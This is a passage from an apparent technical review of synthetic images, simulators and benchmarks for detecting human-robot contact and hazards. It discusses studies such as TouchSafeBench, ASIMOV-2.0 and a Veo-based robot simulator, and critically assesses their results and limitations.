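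Benkedadra and colleagues then trained the same detector on different mixtures, each totaling 3,000 images, and tested it on 300 real photographs. The table gives the results in percent. The last column is the mean average precision (mAP), the AP averaged over all kinds of object, again with an IoU threshold of 50%.

| Real | Unity | Diffusion | Precision | Recall | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
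| 100 | 0 | 0 | 72.7 | 48.3 | 55.0 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 30.0 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 59.2 | 35.7 | 38.5 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 74.0 | 57.4 | 62.7 |
| 75 | 25 | 0 | 55.5 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 48.8 | 33.9 | 33.5 |
| 25 | 75 | 0 | 35.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 35.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 74.5 | 50.6 | 57.9 |
| 75 | 0 | 25 | 65.3 | 45.9 | 50.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 65.4 | 44.5 | 49.4 |
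| 25 | 0 | 75 | 65.2 | 45.8 | 49.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 64.2 | 41.2 | 45.7 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 61.9 | 43.6 | 47.1 |
| 33 | 33 | 33 | 61.7 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 60.0 | 38.9 | 42.8 |

When trained on Unity images alone, the detector missed 94% of the objects in real photographs, despite the domain randomisation. Benkedadra and colleagues blame simplified reflections and textures and unrealistically sharp edges, which the detector apparently learned to rely on. The diffusion images transferred better because Stable Diffusion had learned realistic light and texture from a huge number of pictures. But the diffusion images repeated the layouts of the original photographs, so they gave the detector few new arrangements of people and machines.

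This would explain why a small share of Unity images helped more than the same share of diffusion images. The real photographs supplied realistic textures, and the Unity images added new positions and viewpoints. Recall, the share of objects the detector found, rose from 48.3% to 57.4%. Diffusion images gave the highest precision, but only by half a point over Unity.

The explanation is plausible, but some of the results are odd. Raising the Unity share from 10% to 25% lowered the mAP by 22 points, even though 2,250 real photographs remained. The results for 75% and 90% Unity are nearly identical, although the first mixture contained 750 real photographs and the second only 300. This could be a reporting error. Benkedadra and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of the gain at 10% was due to chance.

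The diffusion method also needs a labelled photograph for every image it makes and keeps that photograph's layout, a limitation that matters more for robots. Redrawing a safe handover produces another safe handover, perhaps with a different jacket and a darker room. A 3D program can create a hazardous scene by changing the layout, for example by moving the gripper into the worker's shoulder.

### How much synthetic data to use

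Another construction study got a different result from mixing real and synthetic images. Xu, Chen and Shi (2025), in *GenVision*, used the image generator DALL·E 3 to make 3,000 pictures from 30 written prompts, without following the outlines of real photographs, and labelled them with an automatic tool. A detector trained on 3,000 real images had an mAP of 81% on 500 real test images. Training on synthetic images alone gave 76%, and training on an equal mix of real and synthetic images gave 85%.

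The mixture raised the score for people from 88% to 91% and for safety helmets from 76% to 82%. Each score is an average over five training runs, so the result is more convincing than one from a single run. In the Mons study, by contrast, replacing half of the photographs with either kind of synthetic image lowered the mAP. The studies used different detectors, objects and generators, so it is hard to tell which difference led to the opposite results.

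*A Synthetic Dataset for Manometry Recognition in Robotic Applications* (2025) found that pressure-gauge detectors worked best when trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic images. Detectors trained on three synthetic images for each real one did about as well as those trained on real images alone. There is therefore no reason to expect 10% or 50% to be right for a cobot cell. An engineer would have to try several mixtures and choose between them using real validation recordings separate from the final test.

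Benkedadra et al. and Xu et al. both kept the total number of images constant by replacing real images with synthetic ones. This allows a fair comparison between the two sources, but a factory would have little reason to throw real images away. A more useful measure for a factory would be the gain from adding synthetic images to all its real ones.

Synthetic images can also help label real ones without entering the final training set. In the study of wireless work cells, researchers trained a preliminary detector on 4,000 synthetic images and 10 real ones. They used it to generate suggested labels for another 440 real images, and trained the final detector without the synthetic images. This keeps unrealistic textures out of the final training, though people still need to check the suggested labels for missed objects.

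### What current simulators can generate

*NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (Gao, Pagnucco and colleagues, 2026) reviews the simulator that Mohammadi Amin and colleagues used. The simulator comes with up to 50 robot models, more than 20 types of sensor, and human characters such as workers and doctors. Its Replicator extension randomises objects, materials, lighting and camera paths, and automatically produces labels, including bounding boxes, object outlines and the distance to every visible surface.

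Isaac Sim can also generate accidents and near misses from a program. The survey, one of whose four authors works for NVIDIA, is generally favourable, but it warns that the simulator needs powerful hardware and is hard to learn. In their 2025 study, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues couldn't get lidar points for moving objects in the simulator, so they used a stationary human figure and adjusted the robot's path by hand for each scene. This is a serious limitation for near-miss datasets, which need to include moving hands and grippers.

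*Cosmos 3* (2026) includes about 123,000 synthetic warehouse clips made with Isaac Sim, 23% of which show a near miss between a forklift and a person. That is about 28,000 near misses, more than ten times the original count of near-crashes in the SHRP 2 driving study. The clips were made to train a world model, an AI that predicts what a robot's sensors will show next, given its actions. The published comparison measures the quality of generated video, not whether the clips help a detector recognise real near misses.

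A dataset's size can also hide bias in which simulated runs were kept. *FactoryNet* (2026) contains 31,428 simulated runs in which a robot arm has a fault. It includes only runs where the fault had a physical effect, so that every label would be correct, and acknowledges that this favours faults that are easy to detect. A collection of near misses could have the same problem if someone removed all the ambiguous ones.

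### Synthetic collisions and real ones

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a detector on synthetic contacts or near misses between people and robots and then tested it on real ones. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* uses its simulated collisions only for testing. *CLASH* (2026) describes a collision model that learned from simulation and a small amount of real data and predicted real impacts better than the simulator MuJoCo, but those impacts were between a robot arm and blocks, not people.

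Road traffic offers better evidence, because surveillance cameras record real crashes. *ACCIDENT*, by Picek, Cermak and colleagues, introduces a benchmark for finding crashes in such footage. In a 2026 competition based on it, entrants had to state when and where each crash happened and what type it was. For training, they had 2,211 clips from the driving simulator CARLA and no labelled real clips. The test used 2,027 real clips.

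The winning entry, *Multi-Stage VLM Pipeline for Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Understanding* (Tatematsu and Takahashi, 2026), used no training. It prompted an existing VLM in three steps and scored 0.57 out of 1. Tatematsu and Takahashi had also tried methods based on the CARLA clips, including a trained image classifier. These improved the score on simulated crashes but lowered it on real ones, so testing only in the simulator would have led them to choose the worse system.

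Bagchi, Jangir and Raskar (2026), in *SynCrash*, trained a network on the synthetic crashes and came 17th with a score of 0.40. They used the network only to find the time of the crash, and relied on a ready-made vehicle detector and geometric rules for the rest. They think movements such as sudden braking transfer from simulation better than appearance does. This makes sense, but they report only overall scores, so readers can't judge the timing separately. The network was also pretrained on dashcam video.

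A third traffic study had more success with synthetic crashes, though the result depended on the measure. *Causal-Entity Reflected Egocentric Traffic Accident Video Synthesis* (2025) generated crash frames from real driving videos that contained no accidents, used the frames to train a program that anticipates accidents, and tested the program on real accidents. Its AP was 0.758, compared with 0.701 for the same program trained on real labelled crashes. But its AUC, which measures how well a program ranks dangerous cases above harmless ones, was lower, at 0.689 compared with 0.774.

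Researchers could already run a similar test for robots with CHICO, the dataset of people working beside a slow robot arm. They could train one detector on real recordings of ordinary work and another on the same recordings plus synthetic collisions. If they kept all 226 of CHICO's collisions out of the training, they could test on all of them, instead of the 21 in the original forecasting test. With a recall of around 50%, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points instead of 21, or somewhat more because the same 20 operators appear repeatedly. They would also need to count false alarms during ordinary work, including the hammering task.

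## Testing AI monitors on simulated contact: TouchSafeBench

An engineer can also set up a monitor without training one, by sending a few camera frames to a general-purpose VLM and asking whether the robot is touching someone or about to. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang tested how well this works. Their benchmark, TouchSafeBench, came out in June 2026, and they revised the study in October.

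All the collisions in the benchmark are simulated, so a low score could mean that VLMs are bad at recognising contact, or only that they are bad at recognising it in simulated images. Wang and colleagues used real recordings to check part of this.

### Scripted people in 49 homes

The simulator, Habitat 3.0, comes from researchers at Meta and puts a robot and a simulated person in a furnished home. The robot is Spot, the same four-legged model as in HARPER, with an arm on top. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) defines two tasks for the robot. In social navigation, the robot must find the person and then follow them at a distance of one to two metres. In social rearrangement, the robot and the person put objects in their places.

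Wang and colleagues recorded ten episodes of each task in each of 49 homes, with each of three human figures:

$$49 \times 2 \times 10 \times 3 = 2{,}940$$

The episodes total about 1.9 million simulation steps, or nearly 18 hours at 30 steps a second. Four virtual cameras recorded colour and depth images: one on the robot's arm, one on the person's head, one above the robot, and one above the person. The files contain no sound or contact-force data.

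The contact labels come from the simulator. For every step, Wang and colleagues saved whether the robot and the person were colliding, using the check described in AI Habitat's documentation page *DidAgentsCollide class*. They also saved the number of contacts between the robot and its surroundings. The simulator's record of a contact point also includes the friction forces and how deeply the two objects overlap, according to AI Habitat's *ContactPointData class*, but TouchSafeBench keeps only the collision flags and contact counts.

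The labels are exact, but they describe simplified bodies. Puig and colleagues check for collisions with a plain skeleton, while the pictures show a separate skin that doesn't affect the physics. In the navigation task, they represent the robot as two cylinders. If TouchSafeBench uses the same shapes, a frame labelled as contact may show a small gap, and one labelled as safe may show the robot brushing someone's sleeve.

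The robot hits the person in 2,159 episodes, or 73.4%. That is about two collisions a minute, double the rate in the CHICO videos. Much of this is due to how the simulated people are scripted. In the navigation task of Puig and colleagues, the person takes the shortest route from one random point to another and doesn't step aside. About half of their test episodes ended in a collision, even with a robot program that had a map of the home and backed away whenever the person came within 1.5 metres.

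Real people avoid some of these collisions. Puig and colleagues had 30 volunteers steer the simulated person with a keyboard and mouse in the rearrangement task. One robot program collided with its partner in 12% of episodes with volunteers and 25% of episodes with unfamiliar computer programs. For a second robot program, the figures were 13% and 17%. The volunteers often moved out of the way to let the robot pass.

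*Robots Ask the Way* (2026) describes a version of Habitat in which simulated people normally steer around the robot but ignore it in a randomly chosen quarter of episodes. Raising that share to half would presumably produce more collisions with the same robot, so the 73.4%, like the share of collisions in Huck's searches, is not an accident rate.

### Two questions and a supply of near misses

In TouchSafeBench, an AI monitor answers two questions about short clips, each consisting of three moments. The first is whether the robot is currently operating safely, touching a wall or a piece of furniture, or touching the person. The second is whether contact is about to happen, with the same three possible answers. Each question has 450 clips, 150 for each correct answer.

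The clips are very short. For current contact with a person, they show the moment of contact and the two simulation steps before it, which span less than a tenth of a second. For imminent contact with a person, they normally show the scene a half, a third and a sixth of a second before the collision. The robot in the earlier example of separation monitoring needed half a second to react and brake, so it would still hit the person even if a monitor answered correctly right after the last frame. A large VLM probably couldn't even answer before the collision. The early-warning scores therefore measure whether a model can recognise an approach, not whether it could prevent a collision.

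Some of the safe clips are near misses, included to catch monitors that raise an alarm whenever a person is close. TouchSafeBench defines a near miss as a moment without contact when the centres of the robot and the person are less than 1.5 metres apart. This definition is generous because the robot is about a metre long and the person about half a metre across, so 1.5 metres between centres leaves a gap of 75 centimetres if the robot faces the person, and a metre if they are side by side. A gap of that size is a correct following distance in the navigation task.

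Wang and colleagues chose the 1.5-metre threshold partly to get enough clips. It gave 523 usable near misses, compared with 115 at 0.8 metres. At 2 metres, the clips looked too much like ordinary walking together. False alarms are harder to excuse at 1.5 metres than at 0.8, because many of the clips show nothing alarming.

The main score is Macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three answers:

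$$\text{Macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1^{\text{safe}} + F_1^{\text{scene}} + F_1^{\text{person}}}{3}$$

Random guessing would give a Macro-F1 of about 33 out of 100. A monitor that always answered "safe" would be right in a third of the clips but have a Macro-F1 of only 17, because its F1 would be 50 for the safe clips and zero for both kinds of contact.

### What the models scored

Wang and colleagues tested two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google DeepMind developed for robots. One human expert answered the same questions. The table gives the results with ordinary colour images. "Two cameras" means the ones on the robot's arm and the person's head, and "map" means an overhead drawing of both paths. The last column gives the percentage of near misses in the early-warning test that set off any alarm.

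| Monitor | Input | Contact now, Macro-F1 | Contact soon, Macro-F1 | Near misses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | two cameras | 50.9 | 41.1 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | all four cameras | 56.2 | 47.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | map | 37.3 | 50.7 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | two cameras | 46.8 | 48.0 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | all four cameras | 51.2 | 48.9 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | map | 39.2 | 49.9 | 28.0 |
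| Gemini Robotics-ER | two cameras | 49.6 | 42.3 | 34.0 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER | all four cameras | 46.3 | 40.8 | 34.0 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER | map | 24.2 | 39.6 | 6.0 |
| Human expert | two cameras | 58.3 | 59.9 | 46.9 |
| Human expert | all four cameras | 74.1 | 75.3 | 22.2 |

Among the models, GPT-5.5 scored highest on current contact, with 56.2 using all four cameras. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on imminent contact, with 51.2 using the two cameras and coloured depth images. Both scores are well above guessing but well below the expert's 74.1 and 75.3.

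With only two cameras, though, the expert scored less than 60 on both questions and flagged nearly half of the near misses. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the images, because a camera near the floor and another on a moving head often don't show where the bodies meet. The extra views seem to have helped the expert far more than they helped the models, but the expert worked through the two sets of clips in a fixed order, so practice may explain part of the gain. The test also used only one expert, so it doesn't measure how much people differ.

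False alarms would be the most obvious problem in use. With camera images, GPT-5.5 flagged about three quarters of the near misses and Gemini 3.1 Pro about two thirds. These rates are rough, because the 95% margin of error with 50 near misses is about 13 percentage points. The number of near misses probably varied, since 77.3% can't come from exactly 50 clips. As with the CHICO forecasts, a larger share of alarms would probably be false in real use, where collisions are rarer.

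The map greatly reduced false alarms, to 34% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the simulator draws the map from the exact positions of the robot and the person. A real system would need reliable tracking to produce such a map, and with that tracking, a few lines of code could calculate the distance and closing speed without a VLM. Wang and colleagues leave a comparison with this kind of geometric method to future work. The omission is important because laser scanners in existing robot cells already measure distance, so a VLM would have to provide something more.

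Gemini Robotics-ER flagged the fewest near misses, only 6% with the map, but it did so mostly by answering "safe". In the same test, its F1 score for imminent contact with walls and furniture was 8.5 out of 100, so it missed almost all of those collisions.

To see whether better instructions would raise the scores, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with three other versions of the prompt on 120 clips per question. The largest gain in accuracy was 3.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Asking for a single letter without any intermediate estimates lowered accuracy on current contact by 5.8 points. When they repeated the original prompt unchanged, GPT-5.5 gave a different answer for about one clip in ten. This hardly affects an average over 450 clips, but it would make an accident harder to investigate, since the same frames might not produce the same answer again.

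### Walls and furniture

The models had the most trouble with contact between the robot and its surroundings. On average, they recognised it in 21.5% of clips, which is worse than guessing, and recognised contact with a person in 39%. When a collision with a wall or furniture was about to happen, they were right 34.1% of the time, and about half of their mistakes were warnings about the person instead.

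The models' written explanations give some idea of the cause. In one clip, a wall fills the arm camera's view. The model described the wall but discounted it because the robot's body is behind the gripper, even though the prompt said the gripper is part of the robot. In other clips, the models described a wall or doorway very close to the robot but still answered "safe" because they saw nothing bending or overlapping. A camera would rarely show either in a light collision. The models did better when a surface blocked the arm camera completely and no person was in view.

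This weakness can also endanger people. A robot that bumps a table can knock a pan of hot water onto someone, and a robot that can't detect that it is against a wall may not detect a hand in between.

The expert compares less favorably with the models at detecting current contact with walls and furniture. With two cameras, the expert's F1 score was 34.2, about the same as GPT-5.5's 34.7 and lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 42.1. With all four, the expert's score rose to 60.2, against 43.1 for GPT-5.5 and 46.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the errors also come from the benchmark's scoring. In 22 of the 150 clips with this label, the robot is also touching the person, but "person" counts as a wrong answer. The expert and both general-purpose models nearly always answered "person" for these clips.

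These contacts come only from the navigation task, because the robot program for rearrangement avoids obstacles. Each of the 1,470 navigation episodes contains at least one, for a total of 8,428 separate contacts, or almost six per episode. Contact with a person, by contrast, ends the episode immediately, so the benchmark has no clips in which the robot keeps pushing a person against a wall.

### Why depth images helped so little

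A depth image gives the distance from the camera to each visible surface, which seems to be the information a contact monitor needs. Wang and colleagues tested nine kinds of input, including colour images, grey depth images, depth images coloured by distance, and combinations of these. Some of the depth images came from the simulator, and a program estimated others from the colour images.

Depth images did not reliably help the models. Replacing colour images from the two cameras with coloured depth raised GPT-5.5's score for imminent contact from 41.1 to 46.3, but lowered its score for current contact from 50.9 to 32.0. With the same change, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3 points higher for imminent contact and 2 points lower for current contact, but these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Gemini Robotics-ER scored lower on both. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro coloured depth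 from all four cameras raised its false-alarm rate on near misses from 62% to 88%.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a depth image measures distance from the lens, whereas a collision depends on distance from the robot's body. Converting one into the other requires the camera's position on the robot and the robot's exact shape. The dataset includes the camera positions, but none of the tested inputs combined them with the shape of the body. Many cars help drivers with a similar problem by drawing guide lines on the rear-camera screen when they park. Wang and colleagues suggest drawing the robot's outline on the floor in the same way, though they haven't tested it.

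The depth files also divide ten metres into 255 steps of about 4 centimetres each, so even a perfect calculation couldn't separate a touch from a gap of 2 centimetres. This limit can't explain most of the errors, because the models also confused contact with distances of a metre or more.

### A check on real recordings

Wang and colleagues built a smaller version of the test from real pictures to find out whether the simulated ones were to blame. The real pictures came from *THÖR-MAGNI*, in which Schreiter, Rodrigues de Almeida and colleagues (2024) recorded 40 people walking around a laboratory at Örebro University in Sweden, in 52 four-minute runs. The participants drew cards that showed where to go next, or carried boxes, buckets and a poster stand. A motion-capture system used markers on bicycle helmets to track each head to within a few millimetres, and some participants wore glasses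 that filmed the view ahead.

A wheeled robot was in the room throughout and stood still in nearly half of the runs. In the others, an experimenter either drove it by remote control or watched it drive itself, ready to stop it. These precautions were right for the volunteers, but they mean that the recordings contain no contact with the robot. Schreiter and colleagues also removed the sound from the public videos to protect privacy.

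Because the clips showed no collisions, the three original answers could not distinguish between them. Wang and colleagues instead asked GPT-5.5 whether the robot and the person wearing the camera were less than a metre apart and, separately, whether they soon would be. They used 50 clips for each question. The correct answer was yes for 25 clips and no for the other 25, which included 12 near misses, with a closest distance between 1 and 1.5 metres, and 13 clips in which the robot stayed well away.

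| | Less than a metre apart now | Less than a metre apart soon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 26 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Close approaches recognised | 17 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Near misses flagged | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Distant robots flagged | 6 of 13 | 8 of 13 |

GPT-5.5 judged the current state correctly 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. It judged the approach correctly 66% of the time, which is probably better than chance, though the margin of error is 14 points.

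GPT-5.5 also had to estimate the distance in each frame. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the motion-capture measurements (0.24). It placed the robot within a metre in six of 20 frames where the robot was more than 2 metres away. Its final answer matched its own estimates in 49 of 50 clips, so it applied the one-metre rule correctly, but to the wrong distances. The estimates were better in the clips about an approach (a correlation of 0.44), probably because those frames are half a second apart rather than a tenth of a second, so the robot visibly grows or moves between them.

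Many of the false alarms about a distant robot may have occurred simply because the camera turns with the wearer's head, which often left the robot out of the picture. GPT-5.5 still answered that the robot was getting closer.

This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 judged distances badly and raised too many alarms in both real and simulated pictures. Wang and colleagues' broader conclusion, that the failures are "properties of the task rather than of simulation", is too strong for the failures involving contact, because no real clip shows a robot touching a person, a wall or a table. The weakness with furniture has therefore not been tested on real footage. GPT-5.5 correctly reported no contact in any of the 100 clips, but a monitor that could never detect contact would have done equally well.

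The two tests also have different correct answers for the same situation. When a robot passes 90 centimetres from someone without touching them, the simulated test treats it as a near miss and the correct answer is "safe", but in the real clips the model should raise an alarm. A model could get better at one test by getting worse at the other, so similar scores on both don't show that one predicts the other. Showing that would require testing several models of different ability on both, to see whether those that do well in simulation also do well on real recordings. Wang and colleagues tested only GPT-5.5 on the real clips.

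HARPER would make a closer comparison because the same model of robot filmed its acted collisions. HARPER couldn't test contact with furniture, but researchers can record a robot bumping into a cupboard as often as they like without putting anyone at risk.

### Newer models and other tests

The three models were current in May 2026. The study's October revision still uses them, although OpenAI and Google have since released newer ones. Nobody seems to have published TouchSafeBench scores for the newer models, so the results reflect what VLMs could do in spring 2026 and may well underestimate the best ones now.

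*EgoSafetyBench* (2026), from the end of June, tests VLMs as safety guards on 1,200 scenarios filmed from a robot's viewpoint, with a label for every half second. It also counts needless interventions in routine activity that looks alarming. Its results are similar in that the models had trouble detecting specific hazards, and misleading visual cues could cause errors.

Newer models will be harder to test fairly because TouchSafeBench is public, including its labels. A company could train a model on its clips, perhaps without meaning to. Testers would then need to check a high score on new episodes set in other homes, which the simulator can produce in a few hours.

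## Generated hazard scenes: ASIMOV-2.0 and the Veo robot simulator

The collisions in TouchSafeBench came from a physics simulator, so somebody had to model every home, robot and human figure in advance. With a generative model, a developer can instead describe an accident in a sentence and get a photorealistic picture or video of it. Google DeepMind has used such models for two kinds of safety test. ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark from September 2025, checks whether AI models recognise danger in generated scenes. A simulator from December 2025, based on the company's video generator Veo, predicts what a robot would do in a scene that nobody has built.

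### From hospital notes to test questions

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) based ASIMOV-2.0 on short case descriptions of real injuries from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which collects about 500,000 reports a year from the emergency departments of roughly 100 US hospitals. They used reports from 2023 and rebalanced them by diagnosis so that common injuries wouldn't crowd out rare ones.

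In one hospital report, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. An AI model called the generator turned each report into a short scenario and added an action that a robot or another assistant might take, such as telling the grandmother at once. Another model, the critic, checked that the scenario was complete and close to the report, and that the action wasn't trivially safe or unsafe. The generator revised its text until the critic's score was high enough.

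Five people then answered four questions about each scenario. They chose the most likely injury and its severity, judged whether the action would raise or lower the risk, and rated the severity of any injury that could still happen afterwards. Jindal and colleagues discarded scenarios where the raters disagreed too much, leaving 319.

For the video part, the generator wrote prompts for Veo 3, which produced 5- to 10-second clips of safe situations becoming dangerous. Five raters marked the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. A clip stayed in the benchmark only if at least three of the five agreed on the answers and the times they marked had a standard deviation below one second. Jindal and colleagues also removed clips that looked unrealistic or broke the laws of physics. Of the 287 remaining clips, 94 show a realistic injury and 193 don't, although some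 of these could confuse a viewer.

The last part pairs a picture with a rule about the robot's limits, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". The image generator Imagen produced scenes likely to make a model break the rule, and the model under test has to point at the objects the robot may handle. Jindal and colleagues kept 164 pairs in which at least four of five raters agreed that the picture contained a forbidden object. However, a generated suitcase has no actual weight, so the answer counted as correct is the raters' guess from its appearance.

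### Which accidents survive the filters

The filters make the labels more reliable, but they also change which accidents the benchmark covers. The timing rule probably favours sudden events, such as a fall from a ladder, over slow ones, such as a pan overheating, because people can more easily agree on the last chance to stop a fall. The physics rule probably removes many accidents involving close contact, which are the ones that matter most beside a cobot, because video generators often render contact badly.

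The hospital reports mostly describe ordinary accidents that involved no robot, and the robot in ASIMOV-2.0 is usually a bystander that could intervene. A model's ability to recognise the danger when a child has a pill is useful common sense, but it is weak evidence that the model would detect a gripper moving towards a worker's shoulder.

An earlier version of the benchmark showed robots in its scenes more often. For *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) took real images from robots and people doing everyday tasks and asked a VLM to suggest a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator made the change, and the VLM wrote instructions that would lead to good or bad outcomes. The whole collection, including its text-only parts, contains nearly three million instructions, but people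 labelled only 1,140 of them.

Many of these instructions could be judged without the picture, such as one telling a recycling robot to ignore a child and keep crushing trash. For this reason, and to avoid the unforeseen biases that generated data may have, Sermanet and colleagues also collected 59 scenes by hand. In one of them, the instruction is to place either paper or a finger "under this", and only the picture shows why using the finger is unsafe.

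In ASIMOV-2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the scenarios and was also one of the models tested. People set the correct answers, but Gemini influenced which accidents appeared and how the text described them, and a model may process its own phrasing more easily. The videos could also favour Gemini, because Gemini models wrote the captions that Google used to train Veo, according to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025).

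### Worse with video than with text

Given a written scenario, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each identified the most likely injury more than 90% of the time, with an average of 92.3%. With video, accuracy fell by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, but only modestly for Gemini. Gemini may have had an advantage because it was used in making the data, or it may be better at video. Testing the same models on clips from another company's video generator would help distinguish between these explanations.

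The drop also mixes two effects. A written scenario names the important objects, such as the pill, while a model watching a video has to find them. The text and video sets also differ in size and went through different filters, so one set may contain harder accidents than the other. Giving each model a written description of the same clips would make the comparison cleaner.

The models were also weaker at judging actions than at recognising risks, even in text. The best scores were 74% for the effect of an action and 66% for the severity of the injury that could follow it. Only 41 of the 319 actions increase the risk. These matter most for a robot, but a model could get all of them wrong and still score 87%.

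Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last chance to intervene differed from the raters' answer by 0.75 seconds on average, and was within half a second of it in 56% of clips. The raters differed from each other by about as much, since the filter allowed their answers to vary by almost a second. An average error of 0.75 seconds is still large near a moving arm, because a robot and a person can get two metres closer in that time.

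The direction of the error also matters, because the raters marked the last moment at which a robot could help. Any later answer is too late, even one that is off by only 0.3 seconds and counts as correct. Jindal and colleagues compared early and late answers and found that Gemini tended to intervene earlier than GPT-5. However, they asked when an intervention "could have prevented the injury", so a model can apparently look at the whole clip before answering, whereas a live monitor has to decide before it sees how the scene ends.

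In the picture test, models pointed at a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Rules about the shape and type of the gripper were the hardest to follow. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics version of Gemini on 200 more pairs, with worked examples that list each object and check it against the rule. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of any they tested. Some of this improvement may come from familiarity with the type of picture, since the training and test pictures were generated the same way. The model could also have reduced violations by pointing at fewer things, but this is less likely because its accuracy on a separate pointing test hardly changed.

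### Pictures from accident reports

OSHA's accident reports are closer to industrial work than hospital notes are. *Scene Graph-Guided Generative AI Framework for Synthesizing and Evaluating Industrial Hazard Scenarios* (Acharjee, Ratul and colleagues, 2025) uses 89,068 severe injury reports from January 2015 to January 2024. GPT-4o searched each report for an avoidable hazard, expressed as an object and its condition, such as a ladder on an uneven surface. It found such a hazard in 35,153 reports. In another 25,669, the text was too short or vague to tell.

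Another program grouped hazards with similar wording, and Acharjee and colleagues picked six common groups, including blocked walkways, loose cables and wet floors. None of the six concerns robots. Together they contain 665 reports, less than 2% of the avoidable hazards.

Reports of robot accidents were unlikely to form a group. Sanders and colleagues found 77 robot accidents in the same database for 2015 to 2022. If GPT-4o found an avoidable hazard in the same share of these as in the rest, about 30 would remain, and a group needed at least 30. The reports would also need similar wording, but they described accidents as different as a broken rib in a packaging area and a driverless cart running over a foot.

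For each hazard, a language model generated a scene graph, which is a list of objects, their properties and the relations between them. For a spill, the graph might include a concrete floor with clear water on it and a cart parked nearby. A second language model turned the graph into a prompt, and an image generator produced the image. The graph makes the scene easier to check, but the language model invents most of it. For the accident in Kansas, it would have to fill in whether there was a wall behind the worker.

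Acharjee and colleagues also used the graph to score the pictures. They turned it into statements, such as "the platform is metal", and asked a VLM how likely each was to be true of the picture. The score for the whole picture is a weighted average:

$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j S_j + \sum_k w_k S_k}{\sum_j w_j + \sum_k w_k}$$

$S_j$ is the average score of the statements about object $j$, and $S_k$ is the score of relation $k$. The weights $w$ are higher for the main hazard and its relations, so leaving out the spill lowers a picture's score more than leaving out the cart.

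They tested this on the group about plastic packaging left on floors, a hazard that is easy to draw badly because a strap is small. Four image generators scored between 0.35 and 0.52 out of 1. CLIP, a common measure of whether a picture fits its prompt, gave all four about 0.3, so it didn't distinguish a clear hazard from a vague one. In one low-scoring picture, the warehouse looked convincing, but the loose plastic wrap meant as the trip hazard was hard to see.

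Acharjee and colleagues argue that their score is more informative than CLIP partly because its values are more spread out. This is weak evidence, since random numbers would be spread out too. Their finding that the score fell when they paired prompts with the wrong pictures is more convincing.

A high score also doesn't guarantee a hazard. The language model sometimes added a "wet floor" sign to a scene about slipping, and a picture that faithfully followed that graph would score well even though it showed a risk somebody had already dealt with. In a robot scene, the equivalent might be a closed safety gate or a switched-off arm, and a detector trained on such pictures could learn to raise an alarm about a safe cell. Acharjee and colleagues didn't train a detector, so it is unclear how much their pictures would help one.

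### A video model that follows the robot's movements

These scenes can test whether a model recognises danger, but they are fixed once generated, so a robot in them can't act differently. Choromanski and colleagues wanted to test policies, the neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, so they needed a world model to predict the camera images.

The Veo robot simulator is a version of Veo 2, a model trained on a large collection of ordinary videos, with further training on recordings of robots doing many different tasks. It takes the current camera images and a series of planned robot poses and generates the images that should follow. This is called action conditioning. If the planned poses move the gripper left, the gripper in the video has to move left too, even if moving right would look more natural.

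The policy and the video model then take turns. In simplified form, each round is

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, \ell), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid o_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the set of camera images at step $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $a_t$ is the next series of movements, which the policy $\pi$ plans about a second at a time. The video model $p$ generates the new images $o_{t+1}$, and the policy plans its next movements from those. No real robot moves, and all images after the first set are generated, so a mistake in one round carries over into the next.

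The robot, ALOHA 2, has two arms and four cameras: one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. The views must be consistent, because a cup that stands upright in one and lies on its side in another would give the policy contradictory input. Choromanski and colleagues tile the four images into a single picture, so that the model generates them all at once.

Each new scene starts as a real photograph from the overhead camera, which an image editor (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) alters, for example by adding a pink brush. Another trained version of Veo 2 then generates the three missing camera views, a step called multi-view completion. This is much quicker than building a 3D model of every object, but the overhead picture contains little information about height. If the editor adds a person's hand, the model has to estimate its height above the table, and that estimate can determine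 whether the gripper touches the hand.

### Good rankings and low success rates

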